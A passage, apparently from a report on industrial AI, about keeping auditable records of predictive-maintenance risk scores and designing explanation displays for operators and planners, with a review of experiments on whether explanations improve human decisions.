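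Con Edison's feeder model changed every four hours, so an engineer looking into a failure a week later would find a model 42 versions newer. The inputs can also be lost. The company's cable database held only the current layout. The Columbia team began archiving it in 2005, but they could go back only as far as 2002, using snapshots that Con Edison had made for another programme.

### Replay

Replay means running the stored version of the model on the stored inputs and comparing the result with the stored score. If compressor model 3.2 gives 23.1% again, that is good evidence that the score came from that model and those inputs. If it gives 14%, either the record is wrong or the software's version label is wrong. To replay an attribution that uses Shapley values estimated by sampling, the firm also needs the reference machines and the random seed, the number that determines which samples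 the software draws. Replay can't reveal a loose sensor, because it feeds the same false reading into the same model.

A replay can also differ from the original because computers round numbers as they add, and different processors add in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes an AI training run that outsiders can audit, therefore distinguishes determinism (the same result every time on one machine) from reproducibility (exactly the same result on different hardware), which a replay on a new server needs.

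These differences are usually tiny, and they matter only near a threshold. If s is the score, t the threshold and δ the change in the score caused by the arithmetic, the decision can change only if

|s − t| ≤ |δ|.

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran one small language model on 204,204 records about people to measure how often its decisions changed with the hardware and arithmetic precision. Standard 32-bit arithmetic gave the same decisions as a more precise reference on three graphics processors (GPUs). A faster, less precise setting changed 41 decisions on one GPU and 39 on another. Of the decisions that changed on either GPU, only 38% changed on both.

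The compressor's score is 13 points above the threshold, so rounding could not plausibly have caused its alert. Rounding might have caused an alert for a pump that scored 10.0%. It helps to record which processor computed the score, because an engineer may then be able to reproduce its arithmetic on another machine. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduced a central step of GPU arithmetic exactly on ordinary processors, and the only information this required was which GPU had done the original work.

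### Protection against later changes

After an accident, someone may be tempted to edit the record. The usual protection is a hash, a short code calculated from a record's contents that changes if anyone alters even one character. Each record includes the hash of the one before, so if someone edits Monday's record, it no longer matches the hash stored in Tuesday's. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points out that such logs are older than current AI systems.

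A person who controls the whole store could still edit Monday's record and recalculate every hash after it. In Abak's format, the producer also signs each record with a secret key, which stops outsiders from forging one, and an independent witness signs a statement of the latest hash and the chain's length. A rewritten chain would no longer match the witness's statement. The producer could still rewrite any records it had added since the witness last signed, so the witness needs to sign often.

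Abak stresses that a producer with a valid key can still sign a false report or leave out an event. Omissions are easier to catch with a second source. For example, the number of scores above 10% should match the number of decision records, and each repair in a record should match a work order.

Software is also poor at recognising an empty answer. Brandes made 164 variants of three invented records, each with one defect. An automatic format check caught every missing required field but no other defect, and it accepted a record whose main fields were blank. He also examined 25 published statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small and comes from a different industry, but a firm that makes "reason" a compulsory box should expect some planners to type something like "as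 discussed", so someone has to read a sample of the entries.

### Four uses of a record

To check a single decision, a reviewer asks whether it was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. The reviewer needs the inputs, the display and the planner's reason, but should not see the outcome until after judging the decision. Brandes notes that American courts similarly judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and are suspicious of reasons it supplies later. The planner should therefore write down her reason on Monday, before anyone opens the compressor.

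For an accident investigation, the firm has to keep low scores and the sensor history before the accident as well as records of alerts, because the machine that fails may have had a score of 4% and no alert. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would store sensor data, movements and control decisions. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) specifies that such a device should record continuously. Investigators may also need to know who set the 10% threshold and why. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) calls for records from every stage of a system's life, starting with the decision to commission it.

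Repairing the model takes many records that include outcomes and details of the parts involved. Rudin and colleagues advise firms to record the properties of an old part before replacing it, because otherwise nobody can work out what the replaced parts had in common. If the details of a compressor's new bearing overwrite those of the old one in the database, a later model could associate the old bearing's wear with the new bearing.

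Firms can also learn from overrides, cases in which someone rejects a score's recommendation. Suppose planners reject 40 of 200 alerts. They cite a faulty sensor in 30 of those cases, and technicians confirm the fault in 24. The firm should probably fix its sensors before it retrains the model. It also needs records of the 160 accepted alerts, because many of them may have come from the same faulty sensors.

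### When a repair hides the outcome

All four uses have the same limit. If a crew repairs a flagged machine, nobody learns whether it would have broken down without the repair. Suppose the firm repairs 100 compressors that each scored about 23%, and one breaks down within the week. At least two explanations fit these records equally well.

| | Breakdowns without repairs | Breakdowns with repairs | Breakdowns prevented |
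|---|---|---|---|
| The model is right | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| The model is far too pessimistic | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Retraining on these records could do harm. If high vibration distinguished the 100 compressors from the rest, the new model would be trained on data in which 1% of them broke down, against 1.8% for the fleet. It would give high vibration a contribution of about −0.6, wrongly treating it as a sign of lower risk. Con Edison had a similar problem with its transformers, which it replaced at any sign of trouble. Rudin and colleagues found it hard to determine whether a replaced transformer would have failed, which biased the examples the model learned from.

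Examining the removed parts gives a rough upper limit on the number of breakdowns prevented. Con Edison already examines components that fail, and a firm can do the same with those it removes before they fail. If only 5 of the 100 old bearings are badly worn, and bearings cause nearly all breakdowns, the model is far too pessimistic. If 30 are badly worn, the model could be right, but some of those bearings might have lasted another month.

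A better check is to compare the repaired machines with similar ones that were not repaired, as Con Edison did when it tested its feeders. Suppose crews are short, so another 40 compressors with scores of about 23% have to wait a week, and 9 of them (22.5%) break down in that time. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 12% and 38%, which rules out the explanation that the model is too pessimistic. As with Con Edison's manholes, the comparison is biased if crews go to the worst machines first. The firm can avoid this by drawing lots where the order of repairs doesn't matter for safety.

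Statistical methods can recover some of the missing information. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) recommends survival analysis, which uses the fact that a compressor repaired on Tuesday ran at least until Tuesday. But the standard versions assume that the repaired machines were no closer to failure than similar machines left running, which is doubtful when crews repair machines because they look bad. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) uses past records to estimate how each machine would have fared with more or less maintenance, but the method can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

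A firm could also leave some flagged machines running to see whether they fail. This is sensible for a pump with a spare, where a breakdown would be cheap and harmless. A compressor full of flammable gas is better repaired, even though the firm then won't know whether it would have failed.

### Records and blame

Workers have good reason to be wary of decision records, because a manager who wants someone to blame can easily use a log of who made each decision and when. Hindsight makes this worse. After a breakdown, a score of 23% looks like a clear warning, even though about three in four machines with that score would have kept running.

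Hidden outcomes also make the record unfair to planners who reject alerts. Suppose one planner rejects 20 alerts because she has good evidence that each machine's real risk of breaking down is only 5%, while a colleague accepts 20 similar alerts. About one of the first planner's machines will break down, and the log will show that she rejected the alert. About 19 of her colleague's inspections will be unnecessary, but nobody can tell which. Accepting every alert is then safest for the planner, which defeats the purpose of having a person decide.

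Fear can also make the records less accurate, and hashes and signatures would preserve any false versions. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who had noticed a change in their organisation described it as positive, but some described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them.

Access rules are one answer to this objection. The engineer who retrains the model needs the planner's reason for an override but not her name, and the planner's manager does not need a table of who overrides most often. The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to consider users' different purposes when they protect logged information. But access rules are of little use if managers can suspend them after an accident.

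Recording acceptances in as much detail as overrides is probably more useful, because people then have to give a reason even when they agree with the model. A reviewer can ask why one planner accepted an alert from a sensor with a known fault, as well as why another rejected a sound alert. The record should also include working conditions, such as how many alerts were waiting and whether a crew was free. If a planner had 65 alerts to deal with in half an hour, the person who arranged her workload should have to explain that too.

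Protected reporting lets workers report their own mistakes and near misses without punishment, usually with an exception for deliberate harm or recklessness. These reports can include what a log can't capture. For example, a planner could admit that she accepted an alert without reading it, which would look like any other acceptance in the log. Protected reporting depends on trust, but a firm can't promise that a court or regulator will never ask to see a report.

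## What the decision-maker should see

An explanation display, also called an explanation surface, is the screen, report or message that shows a person how a score was calculated. Four factors contributed to the compressor's score, but the planner's display left out one of them, the new seal. Whether the omission matters depends on who is reading the display and what they have to decide.

### A minute, a week and a year

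| | Control-room operator | Maintenance planner | Site manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | About a minute | A week | A yearly budget round |
| Question | Can this machine keep running at this load? | Which machine gets the crew first, and what should they look for? | Which machines should we overhaul or replace? |
| Useful factors | Those that can change during a shift, such as vibration | All the large ones, including past repairs | Those that recur across the fleet, such as age or make |
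| Useful detail | Current readings and the limit for stopping | Contributions, trends, sensor checks, free crews | Breakdowns and costs per year, with ranges |

The compressor's 23% risk score is of little use to the manager because it covers only one week. If the site has 20 compressors at the average weekly risk of 1.8%, the manager should expect about 19 breakdowns a year and can compare their cost with the price of overhauls. If overdue maintenance appears in half of the year's alerts, the manager has reason to look into the maintenance schedule. As the example of the older compressors showed, this pattern doesn't prove that more servicing would help.

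Siemens' *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023) draws similar distinctions from 36 interviews. Service technicians wanted to know how certain the system was and what had caused an alarm, while developers wanted help with debugging. The paper comes from a vendor, and its interviewees included 11 data scientists but only two service technicians and no control-room operators. This makes it better evidence about the people who build these systems than about those who act on their output.

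### From the event to the available actions

A display should start with the event and the period. "Breakdown by 06:00 on Monday 9 November" is better than "breakdown within seven days", because someone who reads the second version on Thursday may count the seven days from Thursday.

The score comes next, with some indication of how far to trust it. The 23% is an estimate of the chance that the compressor will break down, and that estimate may be wrong. In the earlier example, 9 of 40 compressors with about this score broke down while waiting for a crew, which puts the true rate between about 12% and 38%. Even the bottom of that range is above the firm's 10% threshold, so the planner can order the inspection without a more exact figure.

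The display should show the few largest factors, including those that lower the score. The three factors on the planner's screen would together give 31%, and only the seal, which the screen omits, brings the score down to 23%. For a model with a hundred inputs, the display can combine the small ones in a single line, "all other factors", so that the list still adds up.

Trends are harder to show without misleading people. The compressor's vibration has risen from 4 to 7 mm/s since Thursday. At 4 mm/s, with everything else the same, the score would have been 8%. If vibration keeps rising at this rate, it will reach 10 mm/s on Friday and the score will be 50%. But the model uses only the current reading, so a compressor that has run steadily at 7 mm/s for years would also get 23%, although a planner would treat the two machines very differently. The display should show the trend but label it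 as background, because it did not contribute to the score.

Missing readings need a label too. Software often fills a gap with the last known value, which makes a failed sensor appear to be giving steady readings. A useful display shows whether a missing or doubtful reading could change the decision. If the compressor's temperature sensor had failed, the score would be 10.9% with a normal temperature and 23.1% with a high one, and the machine would need an inspection either way. If the vibration sensor is wrong and vibration is normal, the score is only 5.7%, so it is worth checking the sensor before sending a crew.

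A model will also give a score to a machine unlike any in its training data, and that score looks like any other. Suppose the compressor switched to a heavier gas last month, and the training data include no compressors on that gas. The 9 breakdowns in 40 happened on the old gas, so the range of 12% to 38% no longer applies. Software can check whether each reading falls within the range of the training data, but this misses unusual combinations of ordinary readings, such as a high discharge temperature at a low load. Searching for the most similar past cases catches more of them. If no past case is similar enough, the display should carry a warning, and the staff should use the machine's ordinary vibration limits instead.

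The explanation should end with the actions the decision-maker can take and what each one requires. The planner cannot stop the plant, for example, so she needs to know whom to call if she thinks it should stop.

### The compressor's two displays

The operator's display might appear when the planner's request reaches the control room:

> The compressor has a 23% chance of breaking down by 06:00 on Monday 9 November, compared with an average of 1.8%. Vibration is 7 mm/s, up from 4 on Thursday, and the discharge temperature is high at 112 °C. The vibration sensor was last checked in May. The planner has asked for the load to be cut to 80% now. The inspection is on Tuesday. The compressor should be stopped if vibration reaches 9 mm/s.

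This takes about 15 seconds to read. It omits the overdue maintenance and the new seal, since the operator can do nothing about either during the shift. The 9 mm/s limit comes from the plant's engineers, not from the model.

The planner has time for more:

| Item | Planner's display |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Breakdown by 06:00 on Monday 9 November |
| Score | 23%. Fleet average 1.8%; inspect at 10% |
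| Past cases | 9 of 40 similar compressors broke down within the week; true rate probably 12% to 38% |
| Raising the odds | Vibration 7 mm/s (×5); discharge temperature 112 °C (×2.5); maintenance 40 days overdue (×2) |
| Lowering the odds | Seal replaced 12 days ago (×0.67) |
| Trend (not part of the score) | Vibration up from 4 mm/s on Thursday |
| Data | Vibration sensor last checked in May; if vibration is really normal, the score is 5.7%. One missing temperature reading, filled with the previous one |
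| Similarity to training data | All readings within the usual range; many similar cases |
| Actions | Inspect on Tuesday (no crew free today); ask the control room for a lower load; call the site manager about a shutdown |

The multipliers describe the model's calculation, not what a repair would achieve.

### What industrial users asked for

EXPLAIN, a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, asked industrial users what they wanted from displays like these. Its 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden worked on eight use cases. Its guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, covers mineral flotation (separating ore in a bath of froth), a pulp mill's digester, vibration monitoring and the inspection of circuit boards. The German partners' final report, *Erklärbare Künstliche Intelligenz für die Industrie*, adds electricity-market forecasts, support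 for power-plant operators and maintenance planning for rolling mills.

The researchers observed and interviewed people at work and turned their needs into questions, such as "Has it happened before?" They built prototypes and revised them after user trials. The flotation prototype showed sensor trends, similar past situations, a choice of forecasting models and a shaded band for the forecast's uncertainty. Operators found the sensor trends more useful than the list of models. Some did not understand the band, which is a reason to try plain counts such as "9 of 40". Drawing past trends over current ones could also confuse users.

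The inspection prototype highlighted the part of a circuit board that looked defective and put a picture of a good board beside it. Users liked both. They also valued a chart of how the images were distributed, which helped them spot unusual ones.

The project's most detailed published user study involved operators from the Boxberg power station in eastern Germany. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes a dashboard for a neural network that, like the networks for the wood planer, detects anomalies by its reconstruction error. A ring chart shows each sensor's share of the error. The researchers interviewed five operators, with a few months to 40 years of experience, for about 15 minutes each.

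All five operators gave the ring chart the highest rating, because it would help them decide where to send a field operator. Most gave the same rating to a graph comparing a sensor's actual trend with its expected one, which their existing screens do not provide. They also thought a list of related alarms would be useful, because searching for the right ones takes time. The researchers had doubted that the list would add anything, since the control system already displays every alarm. The operators also wanted plain names in place of equipment codes, because a new field operator might not be able to read the codes.

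The operators agreed that the AI should raise alerts but never act by itself. They were more wary of a button for rejecting false alerts, because a "chronic dissenter" who always clicked it could train the model to suppress alerts about real anomalies.

Across its use cases, EXPLAIN found that operators think in terms of cause and effect, while lists of important factors usually rest on correlations. It also found that operators, unlike designers, often don't distinguish the model from its explanation. A confusing list of factors could therefore lead operators to stop using a good model. The guidebook recommends showing uncertainty and past cases, and filtering explanations to suit the reader's role and experience.

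The ITEA programme, which ran the project, reports in its summary *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries* that four prototypes reached at least level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. One partner, Viking Analytics, now sells a vibration-monitoring tool. The German report also claims that interactive explanations significantly increased trust and efficiency. The Boxberg study doesn't establish this, because it recorded ratings and comments on a demonstration that used old plant data and didn't measure how quickly or how well operators made decisions.

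### Factors or instructions

In their September 2026 survey, *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo argue that factor lists from methods such as SHAP and LIME seldom tell factory operators what to do. For example, a system that scores workers' fatigue identified chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main factors, but its dashboard did not suggest what a worker or scheduler could do about them. They propose instructions for each role, such as "lower the bench 85 cm to reduce overhead reaching", and want researchers to test them with operators and safety managers.

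The Boxberg operators' ratings suggest the opposite, but the two cases differ. When a power-plant sensor contributes heavily to the score, the operator can send someone to the sensor's location. A worker's heart rate can't be used this way. Factor lists are therefore probably more helpful for finding a fault than for choosing a remedy.

An instruction also needs evidence that the action would help, which a factor list can't supply. Software could turn "maintenance overdue: ×2" into "service this compressor", even if servicing would make no difference. Mistakes in instructions can also be hard to notice. Pereira and colleagues write of lowering a bench *by* 85 cm, but they presumably mean *to* 85 cm, since lowering it by that much would put most benches on the floor. A worker would notice that error, but might not notice a wrong pressure setting. Engineers should therefore write and test the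 instructions in advance, and the display should show the reading that triggered each one.

### Alarm overload

Operators have to divide their attention between any explanation and their alarms. In the standard definitions reproduced by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), an alarm indicates a problem that requires the operator to act, and an alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

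The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the limits recommended by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, with typical figures from industry:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

These figures are old, and EEMUA's guide is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), but they show how little attention an operator may have to spare. If every alarm came with a 15-second explanation, reading the explanations would take a quarter of the operator's time at the recommended peak. At the oil and gas peak, the explanations for ten minutes of alarms would take 55 minutes to read.

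Risk scores also add alerts. The model in the earlier example raised 65 alerts in 1,000 machine-weeks, so a site with 1,000 machines would get about nine a day, seven of them false. That is a small addition to 144 alarms, but the alerts may not be evenly spread. A heatwave could raise the discharge temperature of every compressor and produce dozens of alerts in an hour, when the control room is already busy.

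The definition of an alarm suggests that the operator should get an alert only when there is something to do now, such as cutting the load. A 23% risk over the next week calls for an inspection, which is the planner's job, so it should go into her queue without sounding in the control room. The full explanation can stay hidden until someone opens it, which the Boxberg operators preferred because their screens were already crowded.

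Some explanations can reduce the operator's workload. A display that groups 30 alarms under one failed cooling pump saves the operator from working out the connection. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* similarly advises companies to look beyond the number of alarms when trying to improve an operator's grasp of the situation.

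### Recommending an action or setting out the evidence

The planner's original screen showed "23%: inspect", followed by reasons to inspect. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this approach "recommend and defend". In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes an alternative, evaluative AI, in which the system presents evidence for and against each option, without necessarily recommending one, and the person chooses which options to examine.

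Miller argues that a recommendation draws people's attention to one answer, and that the usual explanation only helps to defend that answer, so someone who disagrees gets no help in developing another idea. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best made an early guess and then looked for evidence against it.

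One way to measure such evidence is the weight of evidence, which Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used to build an evaluative display. For a hypothesis h and a reading x, it is

ln [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ].

This is what each sign contributes in the naive Bayes model described earlier, so the compressor's vibration has a weight of +1.6 for "breakdown" and −1.6 for "no breakdown". With only these two hypotheses, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so a list of factors that raise and lower the score already contains everything. The evaluative approach has more to offer when there are several possible causes:

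| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | Vibration rising since Thursday | The bearing is only a year old |
| Loose vibration sensor | Last checked in May | Discharge temperature, from a separate sensor, is also high |
| Badly fitted seal | Vibration began to rise eight days after the seal was replaced | Compressors with new seals usually break down less often |

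The model's factor list presents the new seal only as a reason for reassurance. This table also lists it as a possible cause, so a technician who has seen the table will probably check the seal. The risk model can't produce the table alone, because someone has to supply the possible causes and work out what each would look like in the data. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests using formal models of argument, in which different systems could contribute and dispute evidence, but it is a research agenda rather than a finished tool.

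The main argument for recommendations is that they save time and effort. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports that, in a word-puzzle experiment, people took 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored the evidence without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation. Le and colleagues found no such difference when people judged house prices. Miller accepts that evaluative AI will probably require more mental effort, and that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations. He recommends this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where there is time to explore.

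That rules it out for an operator with a minute to decide, who is better served by an action that engineers have agreed on in advance. A planner with 65 alerts can't study a table of causes for each one. She could accept the recommendation to inspect a cheap pump that has a spare, and open the table for the compressor. The display can also use the best part of Miller's idea by showing the strongest evidence against a recommendation. For the compressor, a line under "inspect" would give the date of the last sensor check and the 5.7% score that would apply if the vibration reading were wrong.

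## Whether explanations improve decisions

A maintenance planner who sees the factors behind the compressor's risk score may make the same decision as one who sees only "23%: inspect". The case for showing the factors depends on whether they help people tell right scores from wrong ones, which researchers have tested in dozens of experiments.

People can misuse a score by following it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors. A planner who acts on a sound score of 23% and finds a healthy compressor has not over-relied on the score, but she would have if the vibration sensor had been loose and she had ignored the signs.

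Most experiments ask questions with a yes-or-no answer, which makes reliance easier to measure. Suppose the AI is right in a share q of cases, and people follow a share a of its right answers and reject a share r of its wrong ones. The share of decisions they get right is then

qa + (1 − q)r.

The overall share of correct decisions can rise even when people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time. Without explanations, people follow 90% of its right answers and reject 60% of its wrong ones, so they get 88.5% of decisions right. With explanations, they follow 95% of the right answers but reject only 30% of the wrong ones, and get 91.8% right. They now catch half as many of the AI's mistakes, so the explanations have made a planner worse at her job if the firm employs her to catch bad scores.

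A useful measure is therefore the share of right answers that people follow minus the share of wrong answers that they follow. Someone who accepts every answer, or rejects every answer, scores zero. In the example, the difference shrinks from 50 percentage points to 25.

### Score with explanation against score alone

An explanation usually arrives together with a score, so any improvement in decisions may come from the score alone. Suppose planners make the right decision 70% of the time unaided, 80% of the time with a score, and 81% of the time with a score and the factors behind it. A vendor who compares unaided planners with those who saw both can advertise an improvement of 11 points, although the explanation contributed only one. A fair test gives all planners the same score and shows the explanation to only some of them.

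Haag (2026) made both comparisons in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI means explainable AI), a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. It measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much individuals vary. If performance follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a difference of d standard deviations means that a random person from the better group beats a random person from the other with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% when the groups don't differ.

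| People with AI and explanations, compared with | Difference | 95% interval | Chance that the person with explanations does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 64% |
| People with AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 52.5% |
| People with AI alone, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 51.4% |

AI with explanations is clearly better than no AI, but the explanations themselves add very little, and even that may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that its design or reporting distorted the result, for instance through unclear random assignment or the exclusion of many participants. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, but too small to distinguish from zero in those at low risk.

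The type of explanation made no significant difference. The gain was 0.11 for lists and highlights of important factors, 0.07 for similar past examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the intervals overlapped heavily. A firm choosing between these types can't expect the choice alone to improve decisions.

Explanations usually seem to have a small effect in Haag's data, although he concludes that the effect depends heavily on the task and the setting. When he removed five outlying results, the average effect barely changed, to 0.10, but most of the variation between studies disappeared.

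A study would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.09, so a trial on one plant's staff could easily miss it. If a small trial finds a significant gain, either explanations work unusually well on that task or chance has inflated the result.

None of the 33 studies involved a machine or an industrial plant. Participants judged whether borrowers would repay, whether defendants would reoffend, whether hotel reviews were fake and whether mushrooms were edible. The analysis measures only accuracy, not whether an explanation saved time or taught people something useful for later cases. It also leaves out estimates on a continuous scale, such as a probability of failure.

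### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

A study in a factory found a much larger gain. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested 48 Siemens workers in Zug, Switzerland, with an average of 13.8 years of experience. Each worker had 35 minutes to judge 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers had a picture of a good board for reference and an AI "quality score" from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing where the AI suspected a defect.

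The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays.

| | Siemens: score alone | Siemens: with heatmap | Radiologists: score alone | Radiologists: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| AI's right answers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
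| AI's wrong answers rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Gap between following right and wrong answers | 79.9 points | 95.5 points | 30.1 points | 32.9 points |

At Siemens, the heatmap improved every figure in the table, and workers took about five seconds per board with or without it. The gain in balanced accuracy was roughly one standard deviation, more than ten times the average in the meta-analysis. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI did alone.

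The gain came mostly from workers overruling correct scores less often. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, or 2.5%. At that error rate, the formula above gives a share of right decisions by workers of 93.3% without the heatmap and 98.6% with it. Reduced under-reliance accounts for about 95% of that improvement. Workers also became better at catching the AI's mistakes, but this added little because there were so few.

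The radiologists' balanced accuracy also rose with the heatmap, by 4.7 points, but mostly because they became more willing to agree with the AI, which was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays. They found no more lesions, and they rejected fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones hardly changed. The drop in rejected errors is based on only five X-rays and could be chance, but there is no sign of the improvement the researchers had predicted.

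The Siemens result is therefore much better evidence that explanations keep people in charge than the radiologists' result is, even though both show an improvement in accuracy. The Siemens evidence is still limited, because defects were more common than in the workers' normal job and a 35-minute session cannot show whether people would check as carefully after six months with an AI that is nearly always right.

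### When the highlight is in the wrong place

The Siemens heatmaps came from a good model, whereas *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) examined what happens when explanations go wrong. Volunteers from a university participant pool inspected pictures of chocolate moulds, each holding 81 bars, and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. Before each picture, they were told whether the AI had judged the mould faulty. In half of the trials, a red box also marked the suspected fault whenever the AI reported one. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them set how often it failed and in what way.

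Their second experiment had 30 participants and used only fractures, the hardest fault to see.

| What the system did | Share of trials | Errors with verdict alone | Errors with verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault and marked it | 46.7% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Rightly called the mould faulty but marked an intact bar | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Raised a false alarm | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
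| Rightly passed the mould | 23.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| All trials | 100% | 24.3% | 12.5% |

The boxes halved the overall error rate and cut the average decision time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. But when a box was in the wrong place, participants missed the fault more than half the time. The changes in the third, fourth and fifth rows could be due to chance. The first experiment, which used easier faults, had the same pattern. Misplaced boxes raised errors from 17.2% to 27.4%, and correct ones reduced them from 19.3% to 5.0%.

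A misplaced box led participants to reject the AI's correct verdict that a mould was faulty. They checked the marked bar, found nothing wrong with it, searched the rest less thoroughly and often concluded that the whole mould was fine. Eye tracking supports this account. With a misplaced box, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box, and they looked at the real fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. Individuals varied widely, and only a few gave up searching almost entirely.

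The same thing could happen with the compressor. Suppose the 23% is mainly due to vibration, but the software wrongly attributes it to high temperature and the screen shows that as the main reason. A technician finds that the temperature is normal and dismisses the alert. The score was right, and the planner would have been better off without the explanation. This is a practical reason to test whether explanations are faithful before anyone relies on them.

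The boxes also changed which mistakes people made. Without them, about 30% of participants' errors came on trials where the system missed the fault or would have marked the wrong bar. With them, people made far fewer mistakes of their own, and about 84% of their errors came on those trials. The boxes therefore made people's errors less independent of the system's, and a second check is most useful when its errors are independent of the first's.

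The value of highlights depends on how often they are right. A correct highlight on a faulty mould reduced the chance of an error by 31 percentage points, and a misplaced one raised it by 25. If people kept responding in the same way, highlights on faulty moulds would do more good than harm as long as fewer than about 55% were misplaced. A chocolate factory can decide on that basis, but a firm that relies on people as the last defence against a rare and dangerous fault should consider the 54.1% figure first.

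### A simulated control room

Control room operators have to act while a situation is still developing. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 chemical engineering students run a simulated formaldehyde plant through three emergencies, such as the failure of a tank's pressure control. All the students had procedures on screen. One group also had an AI panel that gave the root cause of a predicted failure, sometimes before any alarm, and recommended a control setting.

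The students with the panel reported a lower workload. The findings are less clear on situational awareness, meaning how well people understand what the plant is doing and what it will do next. According to the paper's abstract, situational awareness increased, but according to the introduction, the system could reduce it and encourage over-reliance.

This experiment can't show whether explanations help. It compared AI suggestions with no AI, so any benefit could have come from the recommended settings rather than the stated cause. The researchers also designed the scenarios so that the AI's suggestions were the best available, and measured how closely the students followed them. Because following the AI was always the right choice, the experiment couldn't detect over-reliance.

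Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe 92 participants in four set-ups on the same simulator, ranging from paper procedures to the AI panel. The 47 students were probably half of this group. Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestions straight away. Many preferred the written procedures and turned to the AI only when they had no time to follow them. Some tried to use both at once, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI.

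In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms. An explanation of a risk score would also have to compete for attention. If it appears beside a written procedure, the two should at least use the same names and the same order of steps.

### Pictures and risk scores

The experiments at Siemens and with the chocolate moulds tested explanations of pictures. The Siemens workers had a numerical score, but it described a board in front of them, so they could check it by looking. The compressor's score is about a possible breakdown in the next seven days, which nobody can confirm by looking at the screen.

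The closest experiments to industrial risk scores are those in which people predict an event from a table of facts. Several are among the studies that Haag summarises, and their results are mixed:

- Alufaisan and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict incomes and reoffending. The AI's predictions improved accuracy, but adding the rules behind them made no significant difference.
- Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) asked people to decide which borrowers would repay. Lists of factors changed how participants weighed the information, and sometimes led them to follow wrong predictions and do worse than people with the prediction alone.
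- Goyal and colleagues (2024) also used loans. Explanations generally improved decisions, but brought them closer to the model's biases.
- Wang and Yin (2021) tested four methods on reoffending and forest cover. Showing which factors mattered most to the model worked best on both tasks.

Explanations could help a planner judging compressors more or less than they help an online volunteer judging loan applicants. The planner knows far more about pumps than the volunteer knows about borrowers, and she can send someone to check a reading. But she also has other work to do, and she may not learn for months whether her decisions were right. A firm has no good reason to assume that explanations listing sensor readings would produce the large gain seen at Siemens.

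### Why the results differ

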